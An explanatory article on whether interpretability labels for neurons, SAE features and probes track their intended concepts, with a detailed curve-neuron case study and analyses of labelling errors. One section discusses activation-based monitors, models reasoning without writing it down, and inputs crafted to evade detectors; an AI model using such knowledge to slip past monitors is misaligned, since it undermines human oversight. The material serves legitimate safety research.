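# Does a learned concept in a neural network track what it is meant to track? Evidence from when it activates and what it connects to

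## The question and the parts of a network it concerns

A neural network is a large set of numbers, fitted to examples, that turns an input such as a photograph or a sentence into an output such as a category or the next word. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how networks get from input to output. Much of this research involves labelling parts of a network. For instance, researchers find a part that becomes active on pictures of dogs and conclude that it stands for dogs. Others then rely on the label to explain what the network did or to monitor it for problems.

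A label for part of a network can be wrong even if it matches the part's activity on every test image. Suppose a part of an image network becomes active on every photograph of a tram in a test set and on no other photograph. Every tram in the set stands on rails in a street, and no photograph shows such rails without a tram. The part's activity then fits the labels "tram" and "rails in a street" equally well, and more photographs of the same sort would not help decide between them. To do that, researchers would have to test the part on different photographs, such as a tram on the back of a lorry or an empty street with rails, or examine what the part connects to and what happens when its value changes.

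In this example, the tram is the referent, the thing the part supposedly represents. The rails are a correlate, something that usually appears with the referent. "Unit" means the part under test, which can be any of four quite different kinds of object.

### Neurons, directions, SAE features and probes

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. Each number that comes out is the activation of one neuron on that input. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations change with each input. A neuron "fires" when its activation is above zero, or above some threshold the researcher picks.

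Transformers, the design behind today's language models, have a shared list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Their neurons sit in blocks called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons). Each neuron has an input side, the weights that determine when it fires, and an output side, a fixed list of numbers that it multiplies by its activation and adds to the stream. In many recent models the activation can be strongly negative, in which case the neuron subtracts a multiple of its list. Treating a neuron as the unit of analysis assumes that individual neurons correspond to things people have words for.

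A direction is a fixed set of weights on many neurons in a layer, which combines their activations into one number. If x is the layer's list of activations and w is the list of weights, that number is w·x, the sum of their products. One simple way to find w for trams is to subtract the average activations over other pictures from the average over tram pictures. Using a direction assumes that the network stores the concept along a straight line, so that more of it means further along w.

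A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, small network that finds directions without anyone naming them first. It learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large set. Each direction, together with its activation, is a feature. For feature number i the activation is

aᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·x + cᵢ)

where eᵢ is the list of weights with which the feature reads the layer and cᵢ is an offset, usually one that keeps the feature at zero on most inputs. The SAE then rebuilds the layer as x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, where dᵢ is the direction that feature i contributes and b is a constant. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt x and the amount of activity among the features. Blogger nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, uses the same expression for the transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts a component's output instead of copying its input. In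 nuppal's transcoders for the attention layers of GPT-2, an older language model, some 10 to 20 features fire on each token (a word or piece of a word). All this assumes that activations really are sums of a few directions from a large stock. It also puts an approximation between the researcher and the network, because the features belong to the second model.

A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a label from activations. The most common kind computes w·x + b and converts the result into a probability. People first label which pictures contain trams, and training then finds whatever in the activations best predicts those labels. If the tram pictures are also the ones with rails, a probe that detects rails predicts every label correctly, so training may not produce one that detects trams. A probe for lying could likewise detect something else that distinguishes the lies in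 its training data.

So how a label can be wrong depends on the unit. Researchers name a neuron or a feature by looking at what activates it, and they may guess wrong. A probe is named from the start for the concept it is trained to detect, but the classifier may have learned something else.

### Whether single neurons are fit to carry a label

Neurons are already part of the network, so studying them requires no extra training. Researchers moved away from them because one neuron may be "polysemantic", meaning that it responds to things that seem unrelated. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that fired on both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but for vastly more at nearly right angles. A network could therefore store many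 more concepts than it has neurons, with a little interference, provided that few of the concepts occur together. Each neuron would then help represent many concepts, and its activation would be weak evidence for any one of them. Researchers proposed sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to separate these concepts.

Results from 2023 seemed to support this. Anthropic scored neurons in a small one-layer language model on a 14-point rubric, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project used one language model to explain the neurons of another and counted about 1.7 percent of them as interpretable on its most generous measure. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had started the OpenAI project, cites both figures in an October 2026 essay that argues against the view they had supported.

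In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata attributes the old findings to weak tools and to faults in the architecture of early networks. The people who first studied InceptionV1 could make sense of almost no neurons in its last layer. After changes to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, he finds 99 to 100 percent of that layer easy to interpret. For the language model Qwen3-32B, he counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". In preliminary audits, roughly 90 percent of poles had one main job, another 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. He warns that these figures depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. For example, one neuron he describes began in training by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and ended up firing on "do it yourself",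 which does not contain those letters. Whether that is one job depends on the label, and someone who looked only at the first stage would have labeled it a spelling detector.

The news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) says Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responded to a V shape common to cats and cars. If so, the neuron is simpler than people thought, and the labels "cat" and "car" were both wrong, because it tracked the shape rather than either object. The report also includes dissent from Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models.

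Other work supports parts of the case. In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) had already reported that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with SAE features. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, followed in November. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of its many "expert" blocks. When the researchers ablated (removed) the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert neurons' activations, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9 percent. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Given that description, a judge model could tell passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This is good evidence that the descriptions carry information, but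 weaker evidence that they name the right thing. Random text will seldom contain the referent or its correlates, so a description of the rails might pass as easily as a description of the tram.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) challenges the sparsity result using the same allowed rise in loss, 2.9 percent. It measures how many neurons 23 open models need on each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls with model size, from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Goodfire also left one always-active block out of its count. With that block included, the tested model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, compared with the 8 percent or so implied by the headline figure. Explaining one predicted word of a large Gemma model neuron by neuron would still mean examining a very large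 number of neurons, even if each one were easy to understand.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written under the Anthropic Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) study what a neuron adds to the output rather than what makes it fire. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Their opening example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires on a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on a question about the fourth Gospel. These inputs look unrelated, but the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John" in both cases. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John.

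Both camps may be right about different parts of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the MLP neurons, because interference everywhere would create too much noise. Neurons might then be interpretable one at a time, while directions in the residual stream would still need to be separated. This argument is unsettled, and resolving it would not be enough to show that a neuron tracks trams, since a neuron that responds to only one thing may respond to rails.

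### Four claims inside one label

"This unit stands for X" runs together several claims that can be true or false separately:

1. The unit fires only on X.
2. The unit fires on all X.
3. The unit fires because of X, so that removing X and keeping everything else would silence it.
4. The network uses the unit as X: later units and the output respond to it in the way that would make sense if X were present.

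The first two, specificity and sensitivity, can be measured by counting. Specificity is how often the referent is present when the unit fires (statisticians call this precision). Sensitivity is how often the unit fires when the referent is present (also called recall). Suppose 200 of 10,000 photographs show a tram, and a unit fires on 250 photographs, 190 of which show a tram. Its specificity is 190/250, or 76 percent, and its sensitivity is 190/200, or 95 percent.

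Specificity depends on how common the referent is in the test set. If the same unit is tested on 10,000 photographs, only 20 of which show trams, it will fire on 19 of those and, at the same false-alarm rate, on about 61 others. Its specificity then drops to 24 percent, although the network has not changed. Counting false alarms also assumes that a unit firing on bare rails is wrongly detecting a tram rather than correctly detecting rails. Philosophers discuss this assumption as the problem of error.

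In the test set where every tram stood on rails, the first two claims held perfectly, but the third was undecided. Testing the third requires inputs, made or found, in which the referent appears without its correlates or the correlates appear without the referent. The fourth can fail even when the other three hold, because a probe may detect trams perfectly from a layer's activations while nothing later in the network uses that information. The fourth can also hold under a label nobody had thought of. The "John" neuron fails the first claim for both the password tool and the evangelist, yet its effect on the output is easy to name.

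### What depends on the label

Developers want monitors that read a model's activations, which is one practical reason to check whether a learned concept tracks what it is meant to track. They usually monitor a language model by reading its output and written reasoning, but this is becoming less reliable. Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that reads activations needs units whose labels are accurate. It usually looks for something rare, and specificity suffers most when the target is rare. A companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested single neurons as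 detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

A monitor is also meant to do more than score well on today's text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous blogger testingthewaters (2026) answers Goodfire by citing the field's original motives, including the worry that models will behave in new ways in situations unlike their training data. Those are the situations in which a correlate is most likely to stop tracking its referent.

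The other reason is more speculative and depends much more on the label being right. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed that, given good enough interpretability tools, one could align an AI by retargeting its search. The proposal assumes that the AI forms internal concepts matching human ones, and that it plans using a general-purpose search process that takes a goal as an input. One would find the unit for the desired goal (Wentworth thinks "what the user intends" is a more likely candidate than "human values"), find the search process, and connect the unit to the search process's goal input. People could then set the goal directly instead of hoping that training had instilled the right one. Critics doubt that trained systems plan using general-purpose search. They expect these systems to rely on task-specific shortcuts, which would not carry over to a new goal. Wentworth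 does not think the plan is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal.

Even if both assumptions hold, the plan still needs the unit to be the right one, and under far harsher conditions than a monitor does, because a search process can produce unusual cases that a monitor would rarely encounter. If the "tram" unit in fact tracks rails, the easiest way to activate it may be to lay track. A mild version of this has happened in the laboratory, where agents used by Tigges and colleagues wrote passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens. No one had checked a label against text like that, because the corpus contained none. Even with the right label, the concept may be too vague to serve as a goal. A network learns a concept only as finely as its training task requires, and a system that keeps learning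 could later sharpen a rough idea of "what the user intends" in several directions, some of which its designers would reject.

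## Curve-detecting neurons: one case tested in every way

Around 2020, a team at OpenAI including Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata spent months testing whether ten neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves. InceptionV1 dates from 2014 and is tiny next to current models, but the study is still worth going through in full because the team applied many different checks to the same neurons, and some came out much better than others.

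InceptionV1 learned to sort photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into categories such as breeds of dog. The task did not include labelling curves. The network is convolutional, so each neuron applies the same weights to a small patch at every position in the image and has many activations per photograph. The ten neurons are in a layer called mixed3b, or 3b for short, and respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each neuron to curves at a different angle. The team did its most laborious work on one of them, 3b:379 (neuron 379 of layer 3b).

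Researchers generally agreed that the first layer of an image network detects edges, but disagreed about whether later neurons really detect things like ears or cars. Curves fall between these two cases. A computer can draw any kind of curve, and the neurons that detect curves are close enough to the pixels for a person to trace their connections back to the input.

Much of the disagreement was about whether a neuron detects a concept or something that tends to appear with it. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, considered a neuron that fires on dogs' heads and asked how we could know it wasn't detecting snouts, or a kind of fur that grows only on heads. Automated labelling could make this mistake. Net Dissect, a method that labels a neuron with the category it best matches, matched one early neuron to cats, but the team's own inspection suggested that the neuron detects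 whiskers pointing left.

The team split "these neurons detect curves" into four claims:

| Claim | Meaning | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | Curves make the neurons fire, and not something that accompanies curves | Optimised images, attribution |
| Generality | The neurons respond to many kinds of curve, whatever the radius, brightness, colour or texture | Drawn curves |
| Purity | The neurons have no second, unrelated job | Photographs from the whole activation range, labelled by hand and checked with attribution |
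| Family | Together the neurons cover every orientation | Rotated photographs, drawn curves |

Purity is close to specificity, and generality is close to sensitivity. None of the four properties covers how the rest of the network uses the neurons, which the team studied separately by examining the weights.

### Images built to excite a neuron

Feature visualisation produces an image that activates a neuron as strongly as possible. A program works out how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, changes the pixels to raise it, and repeats. For the curve neurons, the result was always a curve, even when the team added a term that favoured variety among the images.

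In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) treat images optimised to activate a neuron as proof of a causal link between what the images show and the neuron's activation. Everything in such an image is there because it raised the activation, whereas a photograph can also contain things that had no effect on it. If a neuron thought to detect trams actually depended on rails, its optimised image should show rails.

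The images showed slightly more than curves. The two sides of each curve have contrasting colours, and short lines stick out from it at right angles, like the teeth of a comb. The team found this "combing" in other vision models too and could not settle on a cause. Wheels have spokes and clock faces have marks around the rim, so the neurons may have learned to detect lines that often appear with curves as well as the curves themselves. Combing may also be a side effect of how the network builds line detectors out of simpler ones. In either case, "curve" is a slightly incomplete label.

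A more general concern is that optimised images show only what activates a neuron most strongly. The neuron might behave differently at ordinary activation levels, or have a weaker second trigger that a search for the maximum never finds. A person also has to interpret the images, and can misread them. Olah and colleagues used the cat-and-car neuron's optimised images to argue that it responds to cats' eyes and whiskers and to the shiny fronts of cars, and they expressly denied that it responds to anything the two have in common. If Cammarata's newer explanation is right, and the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, then he and his colleagues misread the images despite a great deal of practice.

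### Photographs, clocks and attribution

To see what 3b:379 does at ordinary activation levels, the team sampled photographs from its whole activation range. The neuron sums its weighted inputs, which average about −200 in total, and the network replaces any negative sum with zero. The neuron fires in 11 percent of cases, and the number of firings falls exponentially as the activation rises.

The photographs that activate the neuron most strongly contain curves like those in the optimised images. It fires weakly for curves that are too flat or tilted the wrong way. Totals near zero come mostly from straight lines or images without curves, and the most negative totals come from curves turned more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's angle. The totals thus rank photographs by how well a curve fits, even when the neuron does not fire.

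Many of the photographs at the very top, however, show clocks. Someone who looked only at those could reasonably call 3b:379 a clock detector. To decide between the two labels the team used attribution, which breaks the neuron's total into its parts:

z = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

Here z is the total before the network removes negative values, b is a constant, each h is the activation of a neuron in the previous layer at some position, and each w is the weight on that connection. The product w₁h₁ is the amount that one earlier neuron added to or subtracted from z for this photograph. (The equation omits a further non-linear step in the layer.) The team then visualized these products by generating an image that excites the earlier neurons in the same proportions. For the clocks, the images showed curves.

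This is good evidence against "clock". It is weaker evidence that the neuron never fires by mistake, because this kind of attribution goes back only one layer. It shows that earlier line and curve neurons made 3b:379 fire, but if those neurons had misfired, for example on a patch of texture, the picture would still show a curve.

Cammarata sorted more than 800 photographs by hand, without seeing the neuron's activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves at an opposing angle and unrelated images. The sample contained a fixed number of photographs from each 100-unit band of activation. The groups separated cleanly, and when the neuron fired strongly, the photograph reliably contained a curve. But the neuron also fired on many photographs that he had put in other groups. When the team visualized the attributions for these, many showed faint curves that he had missed. By then he had looked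 at so many curves that he was seeing afterimages, and he found it hard to tell whether a faint curve was really there.

The team concluded that in such cases the neuron is better than a person at finding curves. That may be true, but the attribution pictures would have looked much the same if the photographs had contained no curves. A better test would have been to have a second person relabel the photographs without knowing which ones had made the neuron fire.

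### The problem of weak firing

Sampling equally from each band overrepresents strong firing, because most firing in ordinary photographs is very weak. When the team corrected for this, strong activations became too rare to see on the chart. The neuron fired weakly or not at all on most of the images that now counted as curves, so its sensitivity appears to be very poor.

The team attributed this partly to the rarity of clear curves and partly to labelling errors, so they did not publish a precision-recall curve. To see how the two combine, suppose that 100 out of 100,000 image patches contain a clear curve and the neuron fires strongly on all of them, but the person labelling wrongly sees a curve in 1 percent of the other patches. That adds 999 false "curves", so the neuron appears to miss about nine in ten even though it has missed none. However, a neuron that really did miss most curves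 could produce the same chart.

Instead of counting firings, the team weighted each activation level by its contribution to the neuron's average output, or expected value. If an activation a occurs with probability p(a), its contribution is a × p(a). If q(a) is the fraction of photographs at that level with the label "curve", the share of the output that comes from curves is

Σ a·p(a)·q(a) ÷ Σ a·p(a)

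Weak firings add little to this sum. If the distribution were exactly exponential, the weakest half of firings would contribute about 15 percent of the output and the strongest tenth about 33 percent. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves together account for 55 percent of 3b:379's output.

The weighting is a fair reply to the objection that most firings are weak, because later neurons multiply the activation by a weight, so an activation of 200 has ten times the direct effect of an activation of 20. The team even considered the measure conservative, since some later steps in the network keep only the largest value in a neighbourhood and discard the others.

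This measure gives much weaker support for purity. The other 45 percent of the neuron's output comes from photographs outside the two curve groups. The team explains this as labelling errors or noise that makes the neuron misfire, and this explanation relies on the attribution pictures. The definition of a curve was also generous. Both groups were judged by their resemblance to the neuron's own optimised image, and an imperfect curve could be too flat, slightly off-angle or broken by a corner. The measure cannot test sensitivity, because a curve that does not activate the neuron has a weight of zero. Much the same argument about weak activations has since arisen over SAE features in language models.

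### Drawn curves and their surprises

Curves in photographs nearly always belong to an object, but a computer can draw a curve on its own. The team drew curves over a grid of orientations and curvatures and recorded each neuron's response. The most effective curves produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs, and they had about the same angle and curvature as the optimised images. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. This is probably the strongest single piece of evidence that curves themselves excite the neurons, because the drawings contained no objects such as clocks or wheels.

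The neurons respond to curves with a wide range of radii, and even somewhat to straight edges at the right orientation, which are like curves with an infinite radius. To test whether the neurons might respond to any shape with roughly the right orientation, the team drew angles made of two straight lines. An angle excited a neuron when one side lined up with the curve that neuron detects, and excited it more when the two sides together approximated the curve. In a series of shapes running from sharp angles to smooth arcs, the strongest response rose at every step. The neurons therefore do respond to shapes that are not curves, but more weakly, and the strength of the response depends on how curved the shape is.

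To test the claim that the neurons form a family, the team rotated photographs that excite one neuron. As that neuron's activation fell, the neuron for the next orientation became more active. Drawn curves gave the same result, except that some orientations had no neuron of their own. The team partly explained these gaps by pointing to "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two quite different angles.

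The drawings also exposed a weakness, because barely noticeable changes in angle or curvature moved the activations by several standard deviations. The team expected worse cases to exist, since it had varied only two properties and an image has thousands of pixels that someone could adjust. The generality claim therefore holds for broad kinds of curve but can fail for a particular curve that looks no different from its neighbours. Anyone using such a neuron as a detector would have to worry about inputs designed to evade it.

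Drawn shapes can also suggest the wrong label when a neuron tracks something other than a shape. On drawn curves, neuron 406 in the following layer, 4a, looks like a detector of upward-facing curves with puzzling responses at two other angles. Photographs showed that the neuron fires on the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, which explained those responses. The team decided it was better to call it a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions, and admitted that such choices are partly subjective.

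### How the network builds and uses the neurons

All these checks depend on which images someone thought to try. Reading the weights avoids this problem, and InceptionV1 has few enough layers before 3b for people to do it. The early layers detect small edges. Later ones combine the edges into lines and small "early curves", which the neurons in 3b then combine.

The connection from an early curve neuron to a 3b curve neuron is a five-by-five grid of weights, one for each relative position. When the two neurons share an orientation, the positive weights form a curve, so the 3b neuron adds up evidence for short pieces of curve along a longer one. Early curve neurons with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) shows that the same pattern repeats across the curve neurons,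 rotated to match each neuron's orientation, so someone who understands one of the ten already understands most of how the others work.

The team saw no sign in the larger weights that anything besides curves makes these neurons fire. They could not explain many of the smaller weights, and small weights can add up. Olah and colleagues accept that a second stimulus may exist and argue only that it must be rare or weak. Reading the weights is also somewhat circular, since a weight from an "early curve" neuron is evidence only if that neuron is labeled correctly. Each label must be checked against the layer before it, but in this network the pixels are only a few layers back.

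The neurons' outgoing connections suggest that the network uses them to detect curves rather than clocks. The strongest lead to neurons for circles, spirals, S-shapes and three-dimensional curvature. Curve neurons facing inwards around a centre feed a circle detector in layer 4a, and those facing outwards feed what the team calls an evolute detector.

The most demanding test of the explanation was to rebuild the neurons by hand. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of an artificial version without copying the originals. According to Olah, a small Python program filled in about 50,000 weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers. On drawn curves of many radii and orientations, the handmade neurons respond approximately as the natural ones do. Building them required deciding what every connection should be, so a vague account of edges and lines could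 not have produced this result.

The replacement works less well with varied colours and textures, so the explanation covers how the network detects the shape of a curve better than how it ignores everything else. The test also gives little evidence that 3b:379 responds only to curves. If 3b:379 also responded to something absent from the drawings, the handmade neuron could lack that response and still match it on every drawing.

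Curves may be an easy case, since neuroscientists had already found curve detectors in animals and people expected to see them in a vision network. The same project studied neurons that nobody had predicted. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes fifteen neurons in layer 3a that fire when a patch has fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other, as often happens where an object stands in front of a blurred background. Olah and colleagues believe all of their techniques work on these neurons too, with some changes.

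The team also trained a network in which half of the neurons had to exist in 16 rotated copies. Olah and colleagues report that its accuracy was abysmal, but that it too learned curve detectors. Several ordinary vision networks have them as well, so the ten neurons are unlikely to be a quirk of InceptionV1. These findings are weaker evidence that the neurons are labeled correctly, because similar training photographs contain similar correlates of curves.

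The team had expected to understand the curve neurons in a week, but the work took much longer. In 2020 Olah estimated that the group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, though most of those had been studied far less closely than 3b:379.

### What sparse autoencoders found later

Every earlier check on the curve neurons studied neurons individually. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied SAEs to the same network and tested the learned features on drawn curves, as the original team had done with neurons. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to curves at orientations that no individual neuron detected. The network represented these curves across combinations of neurons, which the earlier checks had not examined.

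One of the double-curve neurons, 3b:359, separated mainly into three features. Two each detected one of its curves, and the third still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was an artifact of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with a heavier penalty on activity. As the penalty rose, the double-curve feature weakened and the two single-curve features grew stronger. This fits Gorton's suspicion, but it also means the number of things 3b:359 appears to represent depends partly on a setting the researcher chooses.

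Gorton calls the paper a very early report and offers examples without a systematic count, so it doesn't show how many of the network's neurons would split in this way. Layer 3b has several parallel branches, and Gorton trained the SAE only on the one containing the curve neurons, wrongly assuming that each feature would stay within one branch. A later run on the whole layer suggested that many features are spread across branches. Curve features were among those most concentrated on the curve neurons' branch, but even the most concentrated feature had only about 80 percent of its positive weight there.

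## When a unit fires on ordinary data

Few units have been studied as closely as 3b:379. A single SAE can have a million features, and most labels come from a much quicker procedure. Researchers run a network over a large collection of text or images, record a unit's activation on every input, and sort the inputs by activation. Someone then looks at the top inputs and writes down what they have in common.

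Language models now usually write the descriptions of what a unit responds to. In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version for sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. They recorded activations over 10 million tokens. For each feature, they gave Llama 3.1 70B a set of 40 excerpts, each 32 tokens long, and marked the tokens on which the feature fired and how strongly. The model then wrote a short description of the pattern. They estimated that labelling a million features this way costs about $200.

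A feature's label depends on which excerpts the labelling model is given. When Paulo and colleagues supplied only the strongest examples, the labels were often concise and accurate for those examples but did not cover the feature's other activity. Excerpts drawn from each tenth of the activation range sometimes produced labels too broad to be useful. The choice of text also affects which features fire. In one SAE with 131,000 features, 15 percent never fired in the 10 million tokens, but only 1 percent did not fire on a collection closer to the model's training data.

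### What the strongest examples leave out

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much of a neuron's effect comes from the inputs that activate it most. They set one neuron at a time to zero in ResNet-50, an image classifier, and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 photographs. On average, the 100 photographs that most activated a neuron accounted for 1.5 percent of the total change. The top tenth accounted for 31 percent and the top half for 77 percent. One well-known labelling method uses only 15 images per neuron, which together account for about 0.25 percent of the effect.

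This is a problem because the other inputs often do not resemble the strongest ones. Neuron 136 in the network's last block activates strongly for snow and skiing and more weakly for dog-like animals. The link may be snow, since ImageNet's categories include Siberian huskies, but someone who saw only the strongest inputs would not guess that the neuron also responds to dogs.

The percentages probably overstate the problem for SAE features. Oikarinen and Weng averaged each neuron's activation over the whole image. That average is rarely exactly zero, so nearly every photograph contributes to the neuron's total activation. An SAE feature is inactive on almost all text, so its strongest examples account for a larger share of its total activation.

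### One neuron with three labels

A list of top examples can also look convincing and be an accident of the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The sentences came from four collections: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they recorded the final layer's 768 numbers at a marker placed before the first word, which people often use to summarize the sentence. They call each of these numbers a neuron, although it is closer to a direction in the residual stream than to an MLP neuron.

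On the Quora questions, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs. On the question-answering passages, they began with a date and described an event, such as a bomber being rammed in 1940. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who looked at only one of these collections would have found a clear label and had no reason to doubt it. All nine sentences printed in the paper contain a proper name, so a broader label might cover all three patterns, but names are so common in Wikipedia that their presence explains little.

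To find out how general the problem was, the researchers looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set had been chosen. Some sets contained the ten sentences that most activated a neuron, some contained the ten that most activated a random direction (weights picked by chance), and some contained ten random sentences. Two people judged each set.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both people found a pattern |
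|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

The samples are small, but the top sentences for random directions formed patterns as often as those for neurons did. There is no particular reason to expect the network to use a randomly chosen direction, so a coherent list of top sentences is poor evidence that a unit has any special role. Each neuron showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

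Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. First, BERT places sentences with similar meanings near each other, so the sentences furthest along a direction tend to be similar. Second, the four collections occupy different regions of the space, so the cluster furthest along a given direction differs between collections. Third, people are inclined to see patterns. One annotator recorded 40 patterns in 25 sets, and another recorded 23 patterns in 40 sets.

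Some neurons did behave consistently. The researchers divided each neuron's activations into fifths and checked whether each common word's frequency rose or fell steadily from one fifth to the next. In the novels alone, 27 percent of the neuron–word pairs showed such a trend, against about 1.7 percent expected by chance. Only 1.9 percent showed it in all four collections, though this is still far more than chance would produce.

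The paper advises researchers to test a label on several datasets. This catches correlations found in only one dataset, but not those found in all of them, such as the correlation between song titles and quotation marks.

### False alarms when the referent is rare

Top examples also say little about false alarms, which outnumbered correct firings in the tram example once trams were rare. Suppose the referent is rarer still, present in 1 of every 1,000 tokens, and a unit fires on 90 percent of those tokens and on 1 percent of the rest. In a million tokens, the counts are:

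| | Unit fires | Unit is silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referent present | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Referent absent | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |

The unit fires 10,890 times, and the referent is present on 900 of those occasions:

specificity = 900 ÷ (900 + 9,990) ≈ 8 percent

If a researcher tested the same unit on equal numbers of tokens with and without the referent, its specificity would be 99 percent.

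The list of strongest examples might still look perfect, because correct firings may be stronger than false alarms. In that case, raising the threshold helps. If half of the correct firings and one in a hundred of the false alarms exceed the new threshold, 450 correct firings and about 100 false alarms remain. Specificity rises to 82 percent, but sensitivity falls from 90 to 45 percent.

### Checking a label against the neuron

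The 2023 OpenAI project scored each label by having GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activation on each token of some excerpts. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. About 1,700 of the 300,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked a random sample of 300 of these labels in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*.

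To test whether a neuron fires on everything its label covers, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each into a sentence. To test whether it fires on anything else, they searched a large corpus for strings that made the neuron fire and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each string fitted the label. They also checked the sentences by hand and removed wrong or ambiguous ones.

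On average, neurons fired on 64% of the inputs that fit their labels, and 50% of their firings were on inputs that fit. Huang and colleagues call the first figure precision and the second recall, because they treat the label as a predictor of the neuron. If the neuron is instead treated as a detector of the thing in the label, 0.64 is its recall and 0.50 its precision. The F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR ÷ (P + R), was 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons scored zero, so the real labels carried information about their neurons.

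The errors included both misses and false positives. A neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to a sentence about Wednesday but not to one about Thursday, and it also fired on a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The test counted any activation above zero as firing, so very weak activations counted as much as strong ones. The specificity also depends on how many sentences of each kind the test included, so it is not an estimate for ordinary text.

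How could such labels have scored above 0.8? Huang and colleagues explain it with a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The OpenAI score used ten excerpts, five that excited the neuron most and five chosen at random. All of the top five contain "2000", where the label predicts firing correctly. The label goes wrong only if a random excerpt contains "2001". If a fraction p of excerpts do, the chance that at least one of the five does is

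1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If p is 1 in 1,000, the chance is about 0.5 percent, so the label would nearly always get a perfect score even though the neuron doesn't fire on half of what the label covers. A test that draws examples from the label's meaning immediately reveals the mistake, because half of those examples contain "2001".

The team also tested whether the network uses these neurons as their labels suggest. They chose tasks that depend on a concept, such as completing a sentence about the year after a given year, and replaced the neurons' values with those from a different input (an interchange intervention). Replacing the values of neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels changed the output about as much as doing so for randomly chosen neurons, except on tasks with numbers, where the effect was somewhat larger. Neurons chosen by measuring which ones fired on the relevant words had a much larger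 effect on every task. No single neuron changed the model's behaviour on any task. This is only weak evidence against the individual labels, since a neuron may do what its label suggests while hundreds of others do the same job.

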